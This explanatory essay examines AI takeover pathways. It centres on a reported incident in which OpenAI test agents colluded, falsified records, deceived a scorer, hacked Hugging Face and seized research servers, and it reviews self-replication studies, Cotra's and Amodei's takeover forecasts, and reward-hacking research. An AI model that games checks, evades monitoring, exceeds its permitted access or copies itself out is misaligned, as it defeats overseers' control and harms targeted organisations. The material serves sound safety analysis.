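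Cotra says in *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that the agents found another way within four hours of setting up their main message board. They had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and had checked that the method worked. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer, the program that marks the test, would check how they had got the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, but the agents spent the next five days trying to get around one.

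### "Sacrifice rational"

From 8 to 13 July, the agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, and others delegated parts of their work in turn. The agents told each other when to wait or stop, though they sometimes got in each other's way. Several projects, each involving dozens or hundreds of agents, aimed to alter the programs they had to attack, the records of what they had done, or the marking of their work.

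Some experiments could only help other agents. An agent might learn something about the scorer by submitting its work in an unusual way, but submitting ended its run, and a mistake could make it fail. Other agents recruited volunteers for these experiments and pressured them. One recruit hesitated because it had a lot of its computing budget left. Another agent told it, "Go. Sacrifice final now." The recruit agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility may be already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

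The recruit had little to lose, because it had already seen a flag that the agents had obtained improperly and expected the scorer to fail it for that. Most volunteers also had little to lose, because they had little budget left. The agent that first thought of these experiments backed out of a riskier one when its own turn came. Cotra says the agents would accept a loss only if it helped the others a lot.

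The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 11 July the agents found a way into the company's systems, and over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board quickly joined in. In their reasoning, they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. OpenAI says that by 13 July they had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Hugging Face said early on that it had found no evidence of changes to its public models.

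The two August reports give different motives for the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the answers. Wijk and colleagues say the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits the order of events better, though some agents also seem to have been exploring in case they found anything useful.

The reports also differ on how far the agents succeeded in falsifying their records. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in falsifying them. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made the record show a different command from the one it ran. These were small, obvious tests, meant to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with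 the false entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI had its first warnings in May. During training, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and started leaving their own. By 26 May, an internal team had seen some of this activity, as well as agents reaching the internet without permission.

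On 27 June, an alert led staff to discover that agents in an earlier run of ExploitGym were using a shared service as a message board. The staff on call let the test continue. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service, and OpenAI discovered that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The company fixed several weaknesses and restarted the tests on 7 July. But the leaders responsible for handling such incidents didn't yet understand how significant the messages were, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

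Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 19 July, OpenAI was alerted when agents took control of some of its own research computers. It connected the two events the next day. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack.

This record weakens one common reply to takeover stories, that somebody would notice. People noticed several times. They saw a test misbehaving, treated it as a technical problem and carried on. (The committee in AI 2027 at least knew what it was voting about.)

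### Six days on site

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and each return visit substantially changed their findings. OpenAI limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' later control of OpenAI's research computers. The investigators couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers.

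OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it allowed only thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where they note it. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. In a footnote, the investigators admit they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

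The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Sol made errors that took them some time to catch, and they can't rule out that it lied to them. Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

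The numbers of agents and messages are probably reliable, because the investigators could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them. The stories about individual agents are less certain, since Sol chose and summarised many of them. The investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, so anyone who argues from this incident to a takeover has to rely on judgement about that.

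### Cotra's route to a takeover

Cotra, whose earlier forecasts Karnofsky used to estimate how many AI copies might exist, went much further. In an essay quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, she wrote that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

She is comparing the July agents with those of about six months earlier, when a typical case of cheating was a single agent editing the tests it had to pass. In July, more agents were involved, and they cooperated more, had more ambitious aims and were more deceptive. She thinks that after another jump of that size, agents could be motivated to try hard to keep a hidden foothold in an AI company. Nobody has a scale for measuring distance to a takeover, so her figure is best read as a strong impression from someone who had seen the evidence, not as a more than 50% chance of a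 takeover.

The route that she describes in the essay, and at greater length to Patel, has four steps:

1. Agents set up a lasting rogue deployment inside a leading AI company.
2. They weaken the systems that might detect them and draw in newer models, by contacting them or by tampering with their training data.
3. The company hands more and more of its work to AI, and the hidden group gradually gains control of that work, including the development of future models.
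4. Governments and militaries come to depend on the company's models, which gives the group a way to seize power over them.

Cotra's scenario resembles AI 2027, but her agents might begin by wanting only to pass an impossible test, whereas Agent-4 already wants knowledge and influence when it begins to plot. She worries most about agents inside AI companies because those companies have the newest models and the most computing power.

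She also expects that within six months, by about the end of February 2027, leading agents will be able to establish a lasting rogue deployment. That would be only the first step toward a takeover, for which she gives no date. She says she is very unsure when AI will start to improve itself rapidly.

### How much of the route the incident supports

The incident is most informative about whether agents could get a foothold. In the period that METR and Redwood studied, the agents had the tasks and computing budgets that OpenAI had given them, and they probably couldn't start new agents of their own. The agents that took control of OpenAI's research computers on 19 July may have been able to do more. Patel points out that at Hugging Face, agents had set up a "self-respawning fleet" that would have survived if people had simply deleted its parts. But there is no public evidence of a rogue deployment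 at OpenAI, and Patel doubts there was one.

Staying hidden is harder than breaking in, and these agents made little effort to hide. They took almost no account of people. Once they controlled the research computers, their activity was so conspicuous that OpenAI's security staff soon shut them down.

Cotra considers this the most comforting part of the story but doesn't expect it to last. The same kinds of models hold conversations with people and understand them well. If the ExploitGym paper had said that people check the results, she argues, the agents might have tried as hard to deceive people as they did to deceive the scorer. That is plausible, since the agents seem to have got their idea of what to hide from the paper. But researchers would need to rerun the main model to find out, and OpenAI has closed off access to it.

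Cotra's forecast also applies only if companies don't dramatically improve their security in the meantime. OpenAI has promised stronger isolation and closer monitoring, so the forecast could turn out wrong partly because companies took the incident seriously.

The attack offers a small precedent for newer models joining in. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. So one model's agents can build on another's work without anyone arranging it. This happened within days, though, and nobody has reported that the agents altered a future model's training.

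It is less clear why a group of agents would want to recruit its successors, because agents that only want to pass a test have little reason to continue once it is over. Cotra suggests that a hidden group might start by helping other agents cheat and gradually get better at keeping itself going. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* similarly warns that selfish, unambitious motives could develop into coordinated, long-term ones while a model is in use. Such a change is possible, but the July agents ran for days, which isn't long enough to show it.

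For the hidden group to gain control of the company, people would have to overlook it for much longer. Cotra thinks they might, because ordinary AI work is already full of careless mistakes, and deliberate sabotage would be hard to tell apart from them. In her own investigation, for example, if Sol had hidden something, she might have put it down to sloppiness.

The agents' cooperation also challenges Barak's argument that developers can use one AI to monitor another without much fear of collusion. Platformer reports that the classifier METR and Redwood used found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did. But the agents had not been instructed to monitor anyone. When OpenAI later ran its usual automatic reviewer on some of the same transcripts, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions. The incident shows that unsupervised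 agents may cooperate in wrongdoing, but it doesn't show that a monitor would help them.

The incident provides almost no evidence about AI power over governments and militaries. Cotra expects that countries will have to rely on AI commanders and drones to stay competitive, and that copies of a single model may run many of them. Patel thinks widespread robots may not arrive until later in the 2030s, or even the 2040s. If so, a hidden group of AIs would have to survive for years before it could use them, and people would have many more chances to find it. Cotra replies that the extra time would also let the group bring in better models and hide more thoroughly.

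### Just doing its job?

Many experts objected to headlines calling the AI "rogue." Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." In *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that ExploitGym exists to test hacking, so no one should be surprised when an AI hacks its way to the answer. Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face* quotes an expert who compared the incident to asking a dog to fetch a ball and leaving the garden gate open.

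These comments came before the August reports, and the dog comparison now looks poor. A dog doesn't know that the park is out of bounds, but the agents' own reasoning shows that they knew the attack broke the rules. They also had instructions to use one particular weakness in one program. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, gave a more accurate description. He told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, without implying that the model had developed malicious goals.

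Critics of OpenAI's engineering have a stronger case. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic precautions would have prevented the attack. She thinks talk of autonomous models suits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products sound powerful. Haldar calls the incident "a systems problem more than an alignment problem" in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*.

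OpenAI's findings support much of this. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the models' full abilities. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its public products could cut the models' tendency to break into systems by more than 99%.

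So the incident gives a poor estimate of how often a customer's agent would do something similar. It is more relevant to the pathways in Anthropic's risk reports that begin inside an AI company, because companies test their newest models there, often with fewer safeguards. Safeguards can also prevent bad behaviour without removing the motive for it. When OpenAI reviewed the main model's training, it found that the model had earned rewards for cheating and for probing systems it wasn't supposed to touch. For example, one agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward.

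Better training might therefore remove much of the problem. Cotra agrees that companies should stop rewarding cheating, but notes that training can't have taught the agents this particular plan, since they had never attacked Hugging Face in training. They combined habits that OpenAI had rewarded with a general ability to plan. She told Axios that relying only on stronger test environments is a "losing battle", because the next agents will be better at finding gaps.

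She is concerned mainly because the agents behaved in some of the ways people fear from a power-seeking AI without needing a desire for power. They worked on projects that lasted for days. They also improved their internet access without a specific plan for using it, because it might be useful to the group later. Seeking that access is a real but modest example of an instrumental goal.

Task-driven misbehaviour is therefore real but limited evidence about takeover risk. It shows that a narrow aim can lead agents to seek access and resources that nobody offered them. METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover whether agents would go on to disempower people for the sake of a test score.

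Some of the disagreement is about language. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, argues that Patel's talk of an AI "civilization" and a "conspiracy" makes the agents sound human and distracts from OpenAI's failures. Cotra, borrowing an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, defends words such as "want" and "plan" as useful when treating something as though it has goals helps people predict what it will do, as it does with a company or an ant. She adds that the agents' goals are very unlike human ones, so Olson's caution is still worthwhile.

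### Other companies' models

Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, attacked real organisations during tests in 2026, in the four break-ins and the British government test. In the four break-ins, the models treated real systems as part of a simulation, which makes their actions more excusable than those of OpenAI's agents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

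The Hugging Face attack stands out for the number of agents involved and how closely they cooperated. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a "collective" of agents attacking someone without authorisation. Willingness to cheat is much more common. According to Platformer, a UK AI Security Institute study of cybersecurity tests found that every model it examined tried to cheat at least sometimes. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that no company has a robust solution and that the right response was to act "as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us".

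## An AI that spreads across the internet

OpenAI could end the July attack by switching off the model behind it. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) of agents that would be much harder to get rid of. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the July swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet" and hold it with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that follow the hijacker's orders. He estimated the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and expected it to keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

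The essay came out on 12 September 2026, so the window runs from March to September 2027. Amodei was forecasting what agents could do, which is weaker than saying they will do it. Some of the coverage changed the numbers. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) shortened the window to "within half a year" in its opening paragraph, and *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) lowered the damage estimate to billions.

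### Same behaviour, more ability

The July agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, but did little damage. Amodei thinks a group that was just as misaligned but more capable could have caused a catastrophe. He also thinks AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. Such a group may therefore arrive soon.

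The argument assumes that behaviour won't improve much while ability does. There is some evidence that a stronger model can behave worse, at least without its safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, in simulated cybersecurity exercises with the model's usual blocks on hacking switched off. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran some of the agents in the July attack.

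The 6-to-12-month timeline is harder to check. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, notes that Amodei gave few specifics about how a takeover would unfold and seemed to be extrapolating from METR and Redwood's findings about the July agents, whose safeguards were also off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei within hours that companies need to slow down, but that doesn't mean he agrees about the threat to the internet.

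### Rogue replication

The worry predates the July attack. In 2024 METR described a threat model called rogue replication, in which AI agents operate with nobody in charge of them. Such an agent would have to obtain computers, earn or steal money, copy itself and evade shutdown.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of new technology, described a version of this to Ortutay. An AI running on a cloud company's hardware would no longer depend on its developer. It would either pay for the service itself or run without the knowledge of the people paying. "They can't unplug you," Aguirre said. These AIs would have many small hiding places instead of the headquarters safe from shutdown that Karnofsky's AIs needed.

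Whether an AI spreads depends partly on whether each copy makes more than one further copy, on average, before somebody shuts it down. If the average is below one, the population shrinks. Even a clever AI could therefore die out if it copied itself too slowly, and a mediocre AI could spread if nobody was looking for it.

Rogue replication also requires more of the computers involved than a botnet does, because a computer that hosts a copy of the AI has to run the whole model, while a hijacked computer in a botnet only has to carry out commands. Amodei's forecast is about a botnet, but much of the argument about it concerns running the whole model.

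Companies have become less strict about this ability in their safety policies. As Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, recount, Anthropic's policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. (Anthropic still assesses self-exfiltration as one of its eight pathways.)

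### What the tests show

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, reported that models' success rate on the institute's simplified self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests, measures four skills separately: getting resources, copying a model's weights to an outside server, setting the model up on new computers and keeping it running there. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task.

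A model that passes a test of each step may still be unable to do the whole task. Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, tested more of the task at once by telling AI agents to break into a server and set up a working AI on it. Some agents refused, so the table gives the success rate with and without refusals counted.

| Model | Released | Success rate when it didn't refuse | Success rate in all runs |
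|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

The rise from 6% to 81% took nine months, and both companies have released stronger models since. Claude's weights are on Anthropic's computers, so Opus 4.6 could not copy itself and instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, a model that anyone can download. The 81% result therefore shows that Opus 4.6 can break into a weak server and get an AI running there, but not that it can escape.

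Some freely downloadable models did copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, small enough to run on a single high-end chip, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues started it on a machine in Canada with one set of instructions. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy copied itself to one in Finland, and the next reached India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human help. The larger Qwen3.5-122B was less reliable in repeated trials, succeeding in 19% of first steps, 9% of second steps and 6% of third steps. Low success rates matter less if a copy can keep trying, although each failed attempt gives somebody a chance to notice.

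The agents did all of this under very easy conditions. Each server had one simple weakness and none of the defences a real company would have, and the agents knew which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world would probably be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model, but they didn't test this.

People may be slow to respond to an AI that is copying itself. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically take 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 figure. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage because it leaves out the time needed to find the next server. Copying an AI also leaves traces, such as very large file transfers, but ordinary work on AI leaves similar ones.

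Researchers had told all of these agents to replicate. By the end of 2025, AISI had no evidence of a model attempting to replicate spontaneously, but models have attempted it when researchers set up the right conditions. In one experiment that Air and colleagues describe, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group.

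The closest case outside a laboratory is much more modest. Franzen reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki, under more than 3,700 identities, and used the wiki to trade answers. Researchers later found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate. The agents were leaving messages on other people's computers but were still running on OpenAI's own. The case suggests that a lot of AI activity can build up on neglected websites before anyone asks what it is.

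### Can anything take over "the internet"?

Security experts objected to the forecast almost immediately. Numa Dhamani, who leads machine learning at the security firm iVerify, told Sabin that the task would be nearly impossible, and expensive, even for AI agents. The internet is made up of many networks running different technologies, so one method of attack won't work on all of them. Dhamani thinks it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice.

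The phrase "spreads across the internet" could cover anything from a very large botnet to control of nearly every connected machine. An attacker could do enormous harm without controlling the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security firm Doppel, told Sabin that agents could have a global impact by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, added that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause real disruption.

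Agents have already tried something like this. Franzen cites a Reuters report that in May OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public collection of ready-made software used by programmers everywhere. Researchers linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages there. So the reply about suppliers is the strongest one Amodei's defenders have, but it supports a smaller claim than his, because harm that reaches every continent is still far short of control of the entire internet.

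The objection about computing power is that a swarm of AI agents needs a model and the chips to run it for as long as it operates, whereas an ordinary botnet costs little to run once its owner has hijacked the devices. Rob T. Lee, of the cybersecurity training organisation SANS Institute, told Sabin that this gives defenders a "leash" they have never had on a botnet. The developer of a commercial model can monitor the agents using it and cut them off. Nobody can cut off a freely downloadable model, but somebody still has to pay for the computing power.

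John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that today's smartest models "require massive data centers just to run them" and that very few places could host one. He said he would take the fear more seriously if there were evidence, even theoretical, that these models could replicate on other systems. That evidence already exists for small models, in results Palisade had published four months earlier. According to Air and colleagues, renting hardware costs $1–2 an hour for Qwen3.6-27B and $5–8 an hour for the larger Qwen model.

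But Thickstun's main point still holds. Amodei's forecast is about agents more capable than the ones in July, which ran mostly on a model that OpenAI had never released. The models that can hide on a single rented chip are much weaker. Air and colleagues acknowledge that, to escape, a leading model would have to get its weights out of its developer's computers, and that it might then need specialised equipment to run. They suggest that it could use a smaller model instead. The smaller model would lack some of the ability that made the leading model dangerous, and might not share its goals.

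This obstacle will probably weaken with time. AISI's 2025 report put freely downloadable models four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is right and the gap stays the same, downloadable models would reach the same level between July 2027 and May 2028. After that, no developer could stop every copy by switching off its own service. Some of those models might still be too large for most computers to run.

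By then people could also release such agents on purpose, and much of the published argument concerns this possibility. Sabin reports that criminals have already switched to open models after encountering Claude's safeguards. Air and colleagues treat deliberate release as a separate threat with fewer barriers, since nobody has to steal the model. Such a release would be misuse, at least until the agents stopped doing what their owners wanted.

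### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from one supplier, the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, crashed its customers' Windows computers around the world. The crashes grounded flights, knocked out some financial companies and news outlets, and disrupted hospitals and government offices, as Ortutay recalls. Microsoft estimated that the update hit about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The damage was widespread because airlines and hospitals depended on those machines.

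CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under two hours. Many of the crashed computers couldn't download the fix, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Nearly all were working again within about ten days.

This supports the reply about suppliers, because one shared product spread the harm across many separate networks. It is weaker support for a takeover. The update broke computers without giving anyone control of them, and a hijacker who wants a botnet has to keep the machines working.

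The recovery also had advantages that people removing a botnet might not have. CrowdStrike knew what had gone wrong and wanted to fix it, and nobody was breaking the computers again as staff repaired them. Against an active opponent, people would have to find every hijacked machine, or at least enough of them, while the opponent tried to hijack more. Whether the botnet would be "persistent" therefore matters more to Amodei's forecast than whether it would cover the "entire internet".

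### From disruption to catastrophe

Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be enormous, but it is less than 1% of the world's annual output. It is also below the $1 trillion threshold Carlsmith set for a high-impact failure, which is only the fourth of his six premises. On its own, the forecast describes a terrible year for the world economy. Amodei makes a further claim, that he expects worse to follow as AI improves.

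The harm would be worse if people lost essential services for longer than they could manage without them. Ortutay lists electrical grids, water, transport and financial institutions as possible targets. A company like Google could strengthen its defences fairly quickly, but schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to do so. Failures in power, finance and politics could also make one another worse, as in the accumulative pathways. An AI that cut off the electricity supply for a long time would also disable itself, as in RAND's pathogen scenario.

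The forecast also leaves the motive unexplained. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and it isn't obvious why agents like that would take over the whole internet, or keep control of it once the test was over. Aguirre told Ortutay that an AI might have no clear reason to hack a hospital, and found it easier to imagine human adversaries using AI to attack critical infrastructure for money or political advantage.

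A botnet that nobody could remove would not by itself kill or govern anyone. The agents would still have to turn control of computers into control of people, or into some means of killing them, while governments and companies disconnected machines and used other AI systems against the agents. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, told Sabin that anyone can invent endless science-fiction plots if they "don't have to show" how the concept becomes reality. Researchers have now shown AI agents breaking into servers and copying themselves, so his complaint no longer applies to the early steps, but it still applies to everything after the botnet.

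## Automated economies that pursue the wrong measures

People might hand a misaligned AI the systems they depend on, so it might not need to break into them. In two well-known scenarios, people do this for years, mostly happily, and no single AI ever seizes power. The older scenario is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He thought AI catastrophe would probably not look like a powerful, malicious machine taking its creators by surprise, and he described a failure in two parts.

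### Fewer reported crimes

Part one depends on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Votes are easy to count, so an AI can try thousands of ways to persuade people to vote for a candidate and keep whatever works. But it can't use trial and error to learn whether that candidate would help create the society those voters want. Christiano expects AI to make people better at pursuing both kinds of goal, but to help much more with the ones that are easy to measure.

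One of his examples is crime. Suppose a city tells an AI to reduce the number of burglaries that people report. That number depends on two things:

reported burglaries = actual burglaries × share that people report

As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 burglaries a year and people report 60% of them, or 600. An AI that gets credit for reducing reports tries many changes and keeps the ones that bring the number down. Some of these prevent burglaries, such as better patrol routes. Others only discourage people from reporting them, such as a longer form or a phone line that nobody answers. The AI gets the same credit either way. If burglaries rise by a fifth, to 1,200, but people report only a quarter of them, reports still fall by half, to 300.

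The city might notice and start asking residents how safe they feel. The AI could then raise their ratings by keeping police failures out of the news. In Christiano's version, law enforcement ends up suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens, although nobody asked for that.

He expects the same thing to happen elsewhere. Companies will pursue profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors will try to do some good with their money, and their advisers will manipulate them into thinking they have. For a while people will notice these problems and improve the measures. Eventually improving the measures will also become too complicated for them, so they will give that job to AI, which will again pursue something easy to measure.

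Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". People may be getting richer for much of this time, and he accepts that thoughtful observers would disagree about whether things were going badly. It is a catastrophe even if nobody dies, because people permanently lose any real say in where society is heading.

### Systems that seek influence

In part two, some of the AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Training tests a huge number of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would also score well, because doing its job is a good way to gain influence.

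Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. It could happen often, because influence helps with so many different goals. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. Once influence-seeking systems exist, they are hard to remove, because if people give more responsibility to the systems that seem nicest, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence.

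At first these systems are useful. Occasionally one fails badly, such as when an automated company disappears with the money it was given. If people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them of a larger one. Eventually society relies on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many of the systems failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes a few systems to malfunction. Their failures worsen the disruption, which exposes more systems to conditions unlike those they were trained in, and those systems fail too.

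This fills a gap in Karnofsky's scenario, which left it unclear how each AI would know that the others were ready to act. Here they don't need to send each other messages. Each one behaves well while existing institutions can reward or punish it, and the same shock removes that reason for all of them. (They would still have to judge the moment correctly, since a system that moved too early would probably be shut down.)

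Automated systems have already failed together on a smaller scale. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People were able to reverse the damage. The crash is a precedent for only half of Christiano's story, because none of the trading algorithms sought influence. Similar AI agents might also share blind spots. Gradient Institute warns in *scaling sameness* that one unusual situation could make them all fail at once, and that a human operator could easily mistake the shared failure for agreement.

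Part one of Christiano's account is what Kasirzadeh calls an accumulative pathway. Part two also begins with society slowly becoming more fragile, but it can end as abruptly as a decisive pathway. Christiano thinks the immediate destruction might look much like any other breakdown of a complex system, but afterwards people would share the world with powerful systems they probably couldn't get rid of.

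### The Production Web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a similar story about companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with software that advises managers. Managers soon find that it can run their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Before long, a group of firms in mining, construction, power and manufacturing, which Critch calls the Production Web, can supply everything it needs.

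At first, people have little to complain about, because goods are cheap and workers who lose their jobs get generous payouts. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, partly because the companies have switched to digital currencies that leave no useful paper trail. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether they are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people are sure which it is, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

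Critch wrote several versions. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules boom and the stricter ones have to relax theirs or lose importance. The fastest version reaches the point of covering the Earth with factories early in its second year. All the versions end the same way because competition to produce more drives them, and fixing or closing one company wouldn't stop the others. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who will still get there if one of them wanders off for a while.

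Such a company might look excellent to its owner. It makes money, sells good products and does only a tiny share of the total damage. An owner who told it to use less water would lose business to a rival, and the water would run out anyway. The law may not help either, since American antitrust policy focuses mostly on harm to consumers, and prices are falling. In discussing the story, Critch added that boards would check in with the software less often, because meetings slow the company down. Each board would wish that the others would stop cutting back on these meetings.

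Christiano disagreed, arguing that a company that keeps its owners happy while drifting away from what they want is simply misaligned. An aligned company could be just as automated and competitive but would use its profits for its owners' benefit, for example by trying to get them water if they were running out. He also thought that looking after people would cost too little to put a company out of business. By his rough figures, an owner who reinvested 95% of their income while everyone else reinvested 99% would still have at least half their original share of the economy after it had grown 10,000 times larger. Critch replied that even small advantages add up if each is too small to make governments step in.

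Christiano has the better argument about the end of the story, since owners dying of thirst would notice, and software that served them would respond. The Production Web story can therefore end this way only if the companies' goals are at least somewhat wrong. Critch's story meets this condition, because the companies' true objectives come from training and nobody fully understands them. Competition then explains why owners keep using them.

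### How models treat a flawed measure

Researchers have found many cases of AI models raising a score in ways nobody wanted, a behavior they call reward hacking or specification gaming. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. Instead, o3 found and returned the answer the scoring software had already worked out, and it interfered with the timer. When METR asked it ten times whether this was what the user wanted, o3 answered no every time. On another task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference.

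Some newer tests look more like ordinary business. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports that every model tested gamed its instructions in most of eight settings. Some models logged invalid sales to reach a quota. Others, working in customer service, sent the link for rating their work to friendly customers more often than to angry ones. As in the burglary example, the measure improves, here the average rating, although nobody gets better service. In four pairs of models, training to reason raised the rate of such behaviour by 32% to 170%. Explicit instructions not to do it reduced it a lot but didn't eliminate it.

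*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is the closest thing to a test of market competition. El and Zou trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In one case, a model instructed to be truthful gained 6.3% in sales while its share of misleading sales pitches rose 14%, though only from 2.28% to 2.60%. One of the two models spread less disinformation on social media after training.

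The latest figures are more encouraging. Luo, Luu and colleagues checked how models had passed a coding test called SWE-Bench Pro in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026). They confirmed cheating on 24% of the tasks they compared for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73% for the later Claude Fable 5, but only 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Test conditions varied, so these numbers don't give a precise trend, but they show that newer models don't always cheat more.

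The newer models may still behave badly in other settings, as GPT-6 Astra did in the British government's simulated cybersecurity exercises. METR shares Karnofsky's worry that if developers punish only the cheating they detect, models may learn to hide it.

### From one task to an economy

These results support the first step of Christiano's story, that a system trained hard on a measure may find ways to raise it that defeat its purpose. They provide much less evidence about the later steps. METR called the cheating it had seen "relatively benign (if annoying)", because it was usually easy to spot. Rates of cheating depend heavily on the model and the test. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) recorded rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this research, declines to infer from such comparisons that larger models generally cheat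 more or less.

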